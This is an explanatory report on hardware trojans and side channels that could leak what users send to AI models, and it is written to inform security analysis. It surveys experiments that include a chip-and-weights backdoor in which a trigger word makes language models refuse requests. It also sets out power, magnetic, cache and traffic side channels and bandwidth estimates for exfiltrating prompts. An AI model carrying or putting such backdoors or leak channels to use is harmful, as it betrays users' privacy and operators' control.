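# Hardware trojans that leak what users send to AI models: prompts, answers and activations

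## What is a hardware trojan in an AI chip, and which user data does the chip handle?

A hardware trojan is a hidden, malicious change made to a chip during its design, manufacture or packaging. The chip still does its normal work, but under some condition the trojan makes it give a wrong result, stop working, or leak data. Research on hardware trojans goes back about two decades, according to *A Survey on the Design, Detection, and Prevention of Pre-Silicon Hardware Trojans*.

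AI models run on accelerators, which are chips built for neural-network arithmetic. The best-known kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies use them to train models and then for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. During inference, every question a user puts to a chatbot passes through the chip, along with any attached documents and the answer. A trojan could steal this data instead of the more obvious target, the model's weights, which are the fixed numbers that training produces and that make up the model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a survey from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists extracting information, corrupting the model and planting backdoors among the things a trojan in a GPU or TPU could do.

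### Triggers, payloads and insertion

A trojan usually has a trigger, which is the condition that switches it on, and a payload, which is what it does once it is on. Some triggers fire when several signals take particular values at the same moment. Others need a sequence of events over many ticks of the chip's clock, as Saravanan, Paria and colleagues explain in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026).

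Attackers want rare triggers because manufacturers test chips before selling them and might notice a payload that ran during the tests. Always-on trojans are therefore uncommon in the research reviewed in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025). Many of the AI trojans it describes are triggered by an unusual input, such as an odd image or a series of them, which assumes that the attacker has some control over what goes into the model. Other triggers depend on the accelerator's control signals, such as repeated accesses to one memory address, in a pattern that ordinary neural-network work does not produce.

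A trojan whose payload rarely runs is better suited to sabotage than to spying. It can corrupt an important answer by running once, but to collect conversations it has to run repeatedly, and each run is another chance for somebody to notice.

An attacker has many opportunities to insert a trojan because no single company makes an AI chip from beginning to end. HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes a typical process in which the owner of a design may pass it to an outside design house, which draws the physical layout. A foundry then makes masks from the layout and uses them to manufacture the chip, and another facility assembles it. *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, groups the opportunities into design, fabrication, and a last stage of assembly, testing, marking and packaging.

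At the design stage, the attacker can hide the change in a licensed block, a ready-made piece of circuitry that chip designers buy. The buyer has no clean copy to compare it with. The attacker can also tamper with the design software, or with the library of small standard circuits that the software assembles into a chip. Saravanan and colleagues studied tampered libraries, which could come from a dishonest vendor or foundry. The designer checks a list of the circuits used, but this list stays the same because the change is inside the circuits.

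At the foundry, an attacker can alter the masks, the metal wiring or the chemical treatment of the silicon. During packaging, they can add circuitry around a chip that left the foundry unaltered.

Large accelerators keep the weights and the users' data in stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which share a package with the processor but usually come from a different manufacturer. The shared package keeps outsiders from tapping the wires between the two, but it doesn't protect the data from a trojan in the memory itself. Lee and colleagues note that some security analyses of GPUs count the stacks as trusted because of this packaging.

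Hicks, a researcher quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, considers the design stage the most likely route, because design resembles writing software and a foundry attacker has a harder time making a trojan both stealthy and controllable. This is his judgement, as there are hardly any cases to count. *Chip Backdoors* also warns that a market in chiplets, small dies from various sellers that a company combines in one package, will make origins harder to trace.

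### Has anyone found one in an AI accelerator?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a deployed AI accelerator. Recent news about insecure AI hardware covers other problems. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes errors that attackers induce in GPU memory, ways around the protections in server firmware, and counterfeit chips. In one experiment it describes, University of Toronto researchers flipped a single bit in GPU memory and a model's accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%. This attack needs no trojan and leaks no data. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) and *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) also report on attacks that change what a model does.

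קאהאן (2026) reported in *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* ("What isn't Nvidia telling?"), for the Israeli site ynet, that the AI chipmaker Nvidia was at the centre of a spying affair in November 2026. The affair concerned the smuggling of chips to China and whether Nvidia could build location tracking into its products. The report mentions no trojan in Nvidia's chips, but it recalls a 2018 Bloomberg story that China had tiny components planted in servers from the American company Supermicro. Supermicro denied the story, and nobody has publicly verified it.

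Takshashila found a "striking lack of publicly confirmed real-world instances" of chip backdoors of every kind, and attributed it partly to how hard a well-made one is to detect. The lack of confirmed cases therefore offers little reassurance, because public reporting would look much the same whether AI chips contained no trojans or a few well-made ones.

In one recent, confirmed case, hidden hardware stole users' data, though the case did not involve AI. In October 2026 Ledger, a French maker of cryptocurrency wallets, said that devices from a reseller in Southeast Asia contained hidden implants. *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases* (Martin, 2026) reports that the implant read the wallet's screen during setup, picked out the 24-word phrase that unlocks the owner's funds, and sent it over the mobile network. *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto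 Wallets?* (Zetter, 2026) puts the thefts at around $102 million, a total that Ledger had not confirmed, and reports further implants in wallets sold in Germany. The implant was an added part, not a trojan inside a chip, but the case shows that someone was willing to build and distribute hidden hardware to steal 24 words from each victim.

### The path of one chat request

Suppose a lawyer pastes a contract into a chatbot and asks for its weak points. Her browser encrypts the text before sending it over the internet, and the provider's front-end server decrypts it so that the software behind it can read the request. The provider may encrypt the text again between its own machines, but each machine that works on it has to decrypt it first. Even with confidential computing (hardware features that encrypt data and isolate it from the machine's operator during processing), an ordinary accelerator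 does its arithmetic on decrypted numbers.

The server's general-purpose processor, or CPU, usually does the next step. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with an integer from a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. It also adds the provider's own instructions and any earlier turns of the conversation. Anyone who has the vocabulary can convert the integers back into the text of the contract, and the vocabularies of many models are public. So the CPU and its memory hold the contract both as text and as token numbers. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls this processor can take data there without attacking the accelerator.

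The CPU then sends the token numbers to the accelerator, commonly over a link called PCIe. If this link is unencrypted, someone with physical access can read the data crossing it. Smith and Ingram cite a 2021 attack that extracted entire models this way, and prompts travel over the same link.

Inside the accelerator, each token number selects one row of a large table. That row is a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. At each layer, the model combines a token's vector with information from the tokens before it and passes the updated vector to the next layer. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state. Activations are all the intermediate numbers the model computes from an input, including hidden states. They don't look like text, so a thief who took them would still have to reconstruct the input from them, which is called inversion.

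Processing the whole prompt in this way is called prefill. The accelerator handles all the prompt's tokens in parallel, and *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) notes that the speed of its arithmetic determines how fast prefill runs. For each token at each layer, the model also computes two further vectors, a key and a value, which later tokens will need. The accelerator stores them in its memory as the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, reaching tens of gigabytes for long documents. A provider may keep it for the lawyer's next question, or move it to cheaper memory elsewhere in the server, so numerical data derived from her contract can remain there after the computation has finished.

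After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software then converts the scores to probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where z_i is the score of token i and T is a "temperature" setting that controls randomness. The software samples the first token of the answer from these probabilities, usually on the accelerator.

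The model then generates one token at a time, a phase called decode. Each new token goes back in at the first layer, adds its own keys and values to the cache, and leads to the next set of scores. The accelerator must read the model's weights and the cache from memory again for every token, so memory speed limits how fast the model can generate the answer. The CPU turns the sampled numbers back into words, the front-end server encrypts them, and the lawyer reads her answer.

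The accelerator therefore handles both the contract and the answer as plain token numbers, along with the many activations computed in between. It normally does not receive the lawyer's name or account unless they appear in the text.

### Many users on a chip, many chips for a model

Reading all the weights from memory to produce one word for one person would be wasteful, so serving software groups requests from several users into a batch, reads the weights once, and applies them to everyone's tokens together. In current systems, requests can join or leave the batch after every token. At any moment, the lawyer's contract may share the chip with a student's homework and a programmer's buggy code. The software tracks which rows of numbers belong to which user, but a trojan in the arithmetic circuits would get the rows without that information.

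Large models also need more than one chip. Noor and colleagues describe models with tens to hundreds of billions of weights running across clusters of accelerators. How the operator divides the model determines what each chip receives.

One method, pipeline parallelism, gives each chip a group of consecutive layers. The chip with the earliest layers needs the token numbers of the prompt. Chips in the middle need only the activations from the previous chip, though the serving software may send them the token numbers anyway. The chip with the last layers produces the scores and, from them, the answer.

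Tensor parallelism instead cuts every layer into slices and gives each chip one slice of each layer. The chips exchange partial results many times per token, so each typically has the complete hidden states but only its own share of the KV cache. Each chip usually receives the token numbers as well. Operators often combine the two methods. Some also run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and send the KV cache over the network from one group to the other.

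A trojan in a chip in the middle of a pipeline might have only activations to steal. The attacker can't choose the chip's position but may not need to, because a change made at the design stage would be in every copy of the chip, and an operator with thousands of copies will put some in every position.

### Side channels and covert channels

Data can leak from a chip through a side channel, an unintended physical or timing effect from which an observer can infer data. For example, a chip's power consumption varies with the numbers it is processing. Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers measured power use during a network's first layer and recovered the outlines of simple input images. They also explain that this is hard on accelerators because many arithmetic units run at once and blur each other's signals, and because most operations take the same time whatever the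 data.

A covert channel is a hidden path that somebody deliberately uses to send data out. It can rely on the same physical effect as a side channel. An observer who works out an image from a chip's natural power use is exploiting a side channel, while a trojan that varies the power use on purpose to encode token numbers is using a covert channel. The covert channel works much better for the thief, because the trojan can pick the data and repeat it until it gets through. The Ledger implant had its own mobile connection, but a trojan in a data-centre chip would have to use a path that already exists.

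### How stealing prompts differs from stealing weights

The first difference between model weights and prompts is size. A model with 100 billion weights, at one byte per weight, fills 100 gigabytes, and half of it is of little use to a thief. A prompt of a thousand tokens fits in about two kilobytes and is useful by itself. At a kilobyte per second, leaking the model would take more than three years, while leaking the prompt would take about two seconds. Lee and colleagues observe that AI chips are harder to attack than encryption chips partly because the secret is so much bigger than a key of 128 or 256 bits. Prompts are small enough to remove much of that difficulty.

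A given model's weights stay the same, so a thief can copy them slowly and stop when the copy is complete. Stealing conversations never ends because new ones keep arriving, and a leak that is much slower than the traffic will permanently miss most of them.

The value of user data also varies far more than the value of model weights. A copy of the weights is worth the same whichever server it came from, and it loses value only as better models appear. A prompt's value depends on who typed it and when. A draft merger agreement might be worth a fortune before the companies announce the deal and nothing afterward. Most of what people type into chatbots would not interest a spy at any time.

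## Which trojans and side channels have leaked user data in experiments?

"Trained to Leak" is the experiment that comes closest to a chip leaking its users' data. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany published the attack in 2024 and extended it in 2025. It reveals a neural network's output for each input through the power the chip uses. The trojan is in the model's weights, so the attacker doesn't have to change the circuits that run the model.

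### A model trained to give away its answers

The Karlsruhe group used FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after manufacture. Several customers can share one FPGA. Their circuits are logically separate but share a power supply, so when one customer's circuit draws more power, the voltage changes slightly elsewhere on the chip. Another customer can measure these changes with a sensor made from ordinary FPGA logic.

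In the group's scenario, the attacker trains a model and passes it to the victim, who runs it on an FPGA. The attacker's voltage sensors are on the same chip, either because the attacker rents part of it or because someone hid them in the device. To prepare, the attacker runs known inputs through a copy of the system and trains a classifier to infer the outputs from voltage readings. During the attack, the attacker only reads the sensors and can't control the inputs, but needs to know when each run starts and ends.

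A model's output normally has only a weak effect on its power use. The attacker strengthens this effect during training, which adjusts the model's weights to lower a number called the loss. The loss usually measures only the model's errors, but the attacker adds three terms based on an estimate of the power each layer would draw. The first lowers the loss when inputs of the same class, such as two pictures of a 7, produce similar power patterns. The second lowers it when different classes produce different patterns, and the third lowers it when power correlates strongly with class. The trained model has a recognisable power pattern for each answer. Its own accuracy fell by about two percentage points in most tests and four in the worst.

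Hardware trojans that leak encryption keys by deliberately varying a chip's power use date back to 2009, but they need an extra circuit. Here the model's normal arithmetic varies the power use, so searching the chip for suspicious circuits won't find the trojan.

The group tested small networks with one-bit weights, which classified handwritten digits, photographs, blood cells or spoken commands. For the largest digit network, the attacker worked out the right output 89% of the time, compared with 56% for a normally trained network of the same design. For photographs, the figure rose from 42% to 75%. These two gains of 33 percentage points were the largest, and the gain for spoken commands was 9 points.

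The normally trained networks also leaked their answers, which could be recovered much more often than the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. The trojan therefore strengthened an existing side channel. *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, also describes how the group reconstructed private images and audio from on-chip voltage without a trojan.

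These attacks are still far from stealing a conversation with a chatbot. The success rates above come from averaging ten runs of the same input, though several of the networks needed only two runs to reach 75%. Averaging up to 100 runs raised the rate for the largest digit network further. Averaging is realistic for a video camera, whose frames hardly change, but a chatbot normally processes a prompt once. Each run also revealed just one label out of about ten, whereas each token of a language model's answer comes from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. The group suggests that the trojan could also threaten GPUs and TPUs because it is in the weights, but the hardware experiments used only FPGAs.

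Retraining the model doesn't remove the trojan either. In a test that assumed the victim knew exactly how the attack worked, further training to undo it lowered the attacker's success by only about 6 points, and stronger corrections made the model itself worse. The attacker must control the original training, so a company that trains its own models is at less risk than someone who downloads a model and runs it on hardware they don't control.

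### A trojan that sends data by radio

In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) added a trojan to the hardware of a small device that has both an AI accelerator and a Wi-Fi transmitter. The trojan reads the model's weights from memory and hides them in the device's normal Wi-Fi traffic. Each Wi-Fi transmission opens with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver synchronise, and the trojan distorts this pattern slightly to encode one byte. An ordinary receiver uses the pattern and then discards it. The thief, who has to be within Wi-Fi range, uses a modified receiver to recover the byte.

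The trojan leaks one byte per frame, or about 3,105 bytes per second on a busy connection. It is always on and sends the weights in a loop. At this speed, it needs just under two hours to leak a 22-megabyte image-recognition model. With a strong signal, fewer than one bit in 100 million arrives wrong. With a weak signal, the error rate rises to about 7 bits in 10,000, which is enough to ruin most of the models the team tested. The thief can correct these errors by collecting up to nine copies and taking the majority value for each bit.

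This would be fast enough for text, as a prompt of a thousand tokens would take less than a second to send. Text also tolerates errors much better than weights do. If each token takes 17 bits and 7 bits in 10,000 are wrong, about 12 tokens in a thousand will be wrong, and a reader could still follow the text from a single copy.

Prompt text would be harder for the trojan to find than the weights. Weights stay in one place in memory, so the trojan can read them in order, repeatedly. The serving software assigns each new prompt a location, and the trojan would have to find the prompt there and send or copy it before other data overwrote it. The experiment doesn't show how hard this would be, because the prototype had no AI accelerator. The FPGA board was too small for one, so the team supplied the weights from outside.

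The trojan also needs an attacker nearby and a radio, which data-centre accelerators don't have. The attack would transfer best to phones, cameras and other wireless devices that run a language model locally.

### Trojans that change results are tiny, but they don't have to send anything

Most trojans built for AI accelerators in research change the model's results. Researchers have measured the size of three recent ones, and readers could easily mistake these figures for the size of a trojan that leaks user data.

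*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits an attack on image classifiers between the model and the chip. The attacker edits the model so that one to three neurons respond unusually strongly to a small square in the picture. A trojan in the chip checks these activations and raises the score of a wrong answer when they are high. The trojan added at most 0.1% to the accelerator's area. It raised power use by up to 3.4% in one design and by less than 0.05% in the others. The paper covers custom chips for small devices and excludes GPUs.

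*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) attacked the software that turns a neural network into an FPGA design. The altered software adds a trojan to the network's last layer. The trojan counts the inputs the chip has processed, then starts changing the scores. In the most damaging setting, a network's accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 93% to 10%. The trojan increased the number of lookup tables, the small units that perform logic in an FPGA, by up to 6.71%, and the number of flip-flops, which store one bit each, by up to 7.49%. Power use stayed within 9 milliwatts of the original.

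*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, November 2026) extended the HAMLOCK idea to language models. Its trojan is the smallest of the three, and its target is the closest to a chatbot. When a trigger word appears, the edited model produces an unusual pattern in which certain activations are larger than certain others. The trojan detects this pattern with at most eight comparisons, then overwrites a few activations with preset values. These values switch on a behaviour that the attacker has stored in the weights, such as refusing to answer. Two models of 3 billion and 7 billion weights refused more than 99% of requests containing the trigger when the trojan was active, and behaved almost normally without it.

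This trojan added 4 lookup tables to the design's roughly 233,000 and 6 flip-flops to its roughly 142,000, and it raised estimated power use by 0.07%. The design runs a toy language model with about 260,000 weights, far smaller than the models in the refusal tests. These increases are differences between two runs of the chip-design software, and Amgain and colleagues note that its results vary slightly from run to run. The trojan was therefore probably too small to measure precisely.

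The language-model trojan writes preset values into an existing register, and its effect leaves the chip as a normal answer to the user. A trojan that leaks data would need extra parts to capture the tokens, store them until it can send them, and encode them on some path out of the chip. Six flip-flops hold six bits, while a thousand tokens take about 17,000 bits. The trojan could use memory already on the chip, but it would need extra logic to manage it.

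The radio trojan gives a rough idea of how much extra hardware is needed to send data. The altered transmitter used 353 more logic units than the clean one, an increase of about 1%. This count excludes the transmitter itself, which the device already had, and the connection to a real accelerator.

Even so, a spying trojan would probably be small enough to hide. A data-centre GPU has tens of billions of transistors, so several thousand extra logic units would be a negligible part of it. It would be harder for the attacker to find the right data and get it out of the building, and none of these three experiments had to do either.

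### Reading a model's output from its magnetic field

Chips also leak text when nobody has tampered with them. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta language model, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. They placed a probe on the underside of the board, next to the processor, and recorded the magnetic field while the model generated text.

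The experiment focused on the last step in producing each token. The processor multiplies the final hidden state h, a list of 2,048 numbers, by a matrix W with one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. The result, z = Wh, is the list of token scores. This multiplication takes about 22 milliseconds on the Raspberry Pi, which is long enough for a detailed recording. The field varies with the numbers in h.

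In the simplest version of the attack, the model outputs one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", "HIV" or "depression", and the attacker tries to identify it. The team recorded each word 2,415 times, converted the recordings into images that show how their frequencies change over time, and trained an image classifier on most of them. The classifier identified the right word in 97.2% of the remaining recordings, compared with 2% for random guessing. When trained on only 250 recordings per word, it was still right 89% of the time.

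Real conversations contain many words that aren't on such a list, so the team trained a second system to estimate h from the recording. Since W is public for this model, the attacker can multiply the estimate by W to rank the whole vocabulary. For words in the training recordings, the right token ranked first 94.3% of the time. For 25 words that weren't in them, the best version of the system ranked the right token in the top 100 in 67% of cases, but never in the top five.

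Narrowing each token from 128,256 possibilities to 100 still doesn't give an attacker readable text. An attacker might be able to choose between the candidates by looking at the surrounding words, but the team did not try this. They did use the estimated h to reconstruct whole prompts (a form of inversion) and recovered the keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. These prompts were very simple, each asking the model to say "hello" and one other word.

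The laboratory conditions also made the attack easier. The team fixed the processor's speed, used a signal from the device to mark the start of the multiplication in each recording, and always made the keyword the second token of the answer. They expect that a real attacker could work around the absence of these conditions, but they say GPUs may be harder to attack because they run faster and do more work in parallel. A GPU in a data centre would also serve many users at once, which would complicate an attack further.

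A trojan would avoid much of this difficulty because it is inside the chip. In the right position, it could copy the token number directly instead of estimating 2,048 numbers from a noisy signal.

### Reading text through the processor's cache

Other researchers have recovered text from local models without measuring equipment. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which several programs share. One program can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache another program has been using.

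Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, used this to find out which entries a language model was looking up in its table of tokens. Their reconstructions of the model's answers had an average edit distance of 5.2% from the true text, or a few corrections per hundred characters. For users' prompts, the figure was 17.3%. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, point out that the attack works only if the CPU does the lookup and the attacker's program shares the model's data in memory. When the whole model fits on a GPU, the GPU does the lookup and this leak disappears.

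Weiss and colleagues attacked a later step, in which the CPU turns each generated token number back into text. All language-model software has to do this, normally on the CPU even when a GPU runs the model. Each token's text is stored at a particular place in memory, so looking it up leaves a trace in the cache.

These traces are too blurred to be used to identify single tokens. The team sorted tokens with similar traces into groups and trained a language model to turn a sequence of groups into a plausible sentence. The attacking program needs no special privileges, but it has to run on the same processor core as the victim's software. It also has to first learn the traces by sending the model its own requests. In one test, 250 requests and about six minutes were enough.

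Depending on the model and the setup, 57% to 93% of the reconstructed text responses had the same meaning as the original, as judged by another language model. These judgements could be too lenient. For example, the model accepted a reconstruction about cyanobacteria and fungi when the original sentence was about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. The attack did worse in realistic conditions. Against OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people can run on their own computers, it recovered the meaning of only 30% of the responses, counting just the opening part of each. The comparable laboratory figure was 62%.

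In both cache attacks, the leak came from the CPU. A perfectly clean accelerator would have made no difference.

### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

The attack in *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) relies on watching a user's connection to a chatbot and needs no access to the computer that runs the model. Chatbots usually send their answers piece by piece as the model generates them. Encryption hides the content of each piece, but anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or a government agency, can still see how large the pieces are and when they arrive.

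An earlier attack used these sizes to work out the length of each token and then guess the sentences. Whisper Leak is meant only to detect whether a user has asked about a particular topic. McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tested it on the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, a classifier given only sizes and timings separated the topic from the rest almost perfectly.

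Conversations about the topic would be much rarer in practice, so McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the attack would work with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

This projection is probably too optimistic, because it relies on the classifier having raised no false alarms in a test with fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions. Zero false alarms would be unsurprising even if the true rate were one in 4,000. At that rate, the observer would get two or three false alarms for every target conversation and would still miss most of the targets. The experiment shows that the leak exists, but it is too small to show that the leak could be used for mass surveillance.

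Google's and Amazon's models leaked less than others, possibly because they send more tokens at a time. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences, including random padding. Each weakened the attack, but none stopped it. They also worked with providers on the first countermeasures.

### How much does one word give away?

Less than six bits of information is enough to identify one word from a list of 50, and that word can reveal everything a user wanted to keep secret. Someone who asks a chatbot about HIV or pregnancy, for example, may have told nobody else. McDonald and Bar Or also give the example of political dissent, which is dangerous even to discuss in some countries.

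An attacker can learn the topic even after getting the word wrong. Alhalawani and colleagues tested their 50-word classifier on recordings of words that were new to it. It could only choose from its 50 words, so every answer was wrong. But its confidence was much higher for new medical words than for new ordinary ones, so an attacker who saw this confidence could infer that the user was discussing their health.

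In these cases, the attacker already knows whose data is leaking. A person with a probe knows whose device they are standing next to, and an internet provider knows which customer is using the connection. A trojan in a data-centre accelerator normally gets a user's text without their name, and the word "pregnancy" from an unknown user is useless to a spy. The trojan would therefore usually have to steal much more than a keyword, or find text that identifies its author.

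### Has anyone built a trojan that steals prompts?

As of early December 2026, no published trojan appears to take prompts or answers from a language-model accelerator in a data centre. Each experiment above lacks at least one part of that attack.

| Experiment | Alters the chip? | Takes user data? | What it ran on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trained to Leak" (Meyers) | No, the trojan is in the weights | Yes, one label per input | FPGA, small classifiers |
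| Radio trojan (Barbaza and colleagues) | Yes | No, it takes weights | FPGA radio board, no accelerator |
| HAMLOCK (Amgain and colleagues) | Yes | No, it changes results | Custom chip designs, image classifiers |
| FINN-Tro (Ahmed and colleagues) | Yes | No, it changes results | FPGA, image classifiers |
| Language-model trojan (Amgain and colleagues) | Yes | No, it changes answers | FPGA design for a toy language model |
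| Magnetic probe (Alhalawani and colleagues) | No | Yes, words and simple prompts | Raspberry Pi CPU |
| Cache attacks (Gao and colleagues; Weiss and colleagues) | No | Yes, whole passages | CPUs of personal computers |
| Whisper Leak (McDonald and Bar Or) | No | Yes, topics | Network traffic of commercial chatbots |

Two of these trojans can already do part of what stealing prompts would require. The language-model trojan detects a word from the activations inside an accelerator, and the radio trojan sends hidden data fast enough for text. Nobody seems to have combined the two, and the channel the radio trojan uses to send data out wouldn't exist in a data centre.

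Limited access probably explains much of the gap. University researchers can't modify Nvidia's or Google's chip designs, so they use FPGAs and open designs that fit on a laboratory board. An engineer at a chip company, or a state with influence over such a company, would not have this limitation and would have strong reasons not to publish.

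## How many bits are in a prompt, an answer and the activations behind them?

A trojan can only send as much data as its path out of the chip allows, so what it can steal depends on how many bits the data takes up. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B serves as an example here because its design is public. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 80 layers and represents each token as a vector of 8,192 numbers. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, the same number as the smaller Llama model in the Raspberry Pi experiment.

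### Sizes from one token to the whole model

With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each token number fits in 17 bits, because 2^17 is 131,072. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 17,000 bits, or about 2 kilobytes. Vocabulary size varies between models, but doubling it adds only one bit per token.

A hidden state of 8,192 numbers, at the usual precision of 16 bits each, takes 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times as many as the token number.

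The size of the KV cache depends on the attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 heads in each layer, but they share 8 sets of keys and values. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists a head size of 128, so each key and each value has 128 numbers. With keys and values stored for all 80 layers, the cache holds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, that is 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure for Llama 2 70B, an older model with the same layout.

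Each layer has about 151 million weights in its attention part and 705 million in the part that transforms each token's vector separately. The 80 layers together have 68.5 billion. The table that turns token numbers into vectors and the matrix that turns the last hidden state into scores add 2.1 billion. At two bytes each, these 70.6 billion weights take up 141 gigabytes, as much as 66 million prompts of 1,000 tokens.

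Suppose a trojan can send 1,000 bits per second (1 kbit/s), about a twenty-fifth of the rate the radio trojan achieved.

| Data from Llama 3.1 70B | Size in bits | Time at 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| One token number | 17 | 0.017 seconds |
| Prompt of 1,000 tokens | 17,000 | 17 seconds |
| One hidden state | 131,072 | 2 minutes |
| Scores for one answer token | 2.1 million | 34 minutes |
| One layer's hidden states for the prompt | 131 million | 36 hours |
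| KV cache for the prompt | 2.6 billion | 30 days |
| All layers' hidden states for the prompt | 10.5 billion | 4 months |
| Weights | 1.13 trillion | 36 years |

Despite their size, the activations contain no more information about the user than the text does, because anyone with the weights can recompute them from the token numbers. A thief who can reach the token numbers therefore has little reason to take the activations, which matter mainly for a trojan in the middle of a pipeline.

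Lower precision makes little difference. Arya and colleagues simulated storing idle caches at 4 bits per number, and at that precision the KV cache would still be more than 38,000 times the size of the token numbers. Much smaller extracts exist for other purposes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes methods for checking a provider's work using "fingerprints" of the activations, typically 5 to 20 bytes per token. But the checker already has the text and uses the fingerprints only to confirm that it matches.

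### How much of the traffic can a trojan capture?

Because new conversations keep arriving, the useful figure for a continuous leak is the share of the text that the channel can carry:

captured share = channel rate ÷ (tokens per second × bits per token)

If the result is above 1, the trojan can send everything.

A server that handles 1,000 tokens a second produces 17,000 bits of text every second, so a 1 kbit/s channel can carry 1,000 ÷ 17,000, or about 6%, of it. After one day, the trojan would have 173 megabytes of unsent text to store somewhere, and it would catch up only if the traffic stopped for 16 days.

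The trojan therefore has to discard 94% of the text. Sending only every seventeenth token would give the spy gibberish, but the trojan could instead send one complete request in 17, which the spy could read.

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports that a single H200, an Nvidia GPU, handled 982 tokens a second when running DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese model, at a comfortable speed for users. The peak across all settings was 2,965 tokens a second. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an installation of 12 servers with eight GPUs each, with prefill and decode on separate servers. Each prefill server processed 52,300 prompt tokens a second, and each decode server generated 22,300 answer tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, a 1 kbit/s channel would capture 0.1% of the prompt tokens from one prefill server or 0.3%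 of the answer tokens from one decode server.

Trojans in several chips would give the attacker several channels, but not necessarily several times as much information. Eight chips that split a model by tensor parallelism usually receive the same token IDs, so eight trojans that couldn't coordinate might send the same text eight times.

A trojan that leaks 1 kbit/s would be too slow to send all of a model's activations. One layer's hidden states amount to about 131,000 bits per token, or 131 million bits per second at 1,000 tokens a second. The trojan could send one token's vector every 131 seconds, and the model would process about 131,000 more tokens in that time.

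### How long are real prompts and answers?

The best public data on ordinary requests comes from OpenRouter, a service that forwards customers' requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, with access to the token counts but not the text. The average prompt grew from around 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 in under two years. The average answer grew from about 150 tokens to 400, mostly because models now generate more "reasoning" before they reply.

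An average prompt is therefore six times as long as the one in the example. It is about 13 kilobytes and would take 102 seconds to leak at 1 kbit/s, while the average answer would take 7 seconds. On the server that handles 1,000 tokens a second, the trojan could leak about 800 complete requests a day out of 13,500.

Programming accounts for most of the growth in prompts. Its share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year, and requests about code often exceed 20,000 tokens. But for models with downloadable weights, about 52% of tokens went to role-play. Many of OpenRouter's customers are developers, so its average prompt is probably longer than what most people type into a chatbot.

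AI agents send the longest prompts. An agent calls a model many times to complete one task, and each call includes the history of the task so far. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median call had about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, 875 tokens of new input and 214 tokens of output. At 1 kbit/s, the earlier context would take 34 minutes to leak, but the new input and the output together would take 19 seconds.

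Nearly all of an agent's traffic is repeated text. In Zhu and colleagues' data, almost 96% of the input tokens came from the cache, and only about 1% were new. The rest were old text that the cache had lost and the model had to process again. A trojan that could skip the repeated text would need about a hundredth of the bandwidth required to send everything.

The serving software already does some of this filtering, because it normally has the accelerator process only the tokens that aren't in the cache. But a trojan that misses the start of a session may later see new tokens without the documents they refer to, because the accelerator holds those documents only as stored keys and values.

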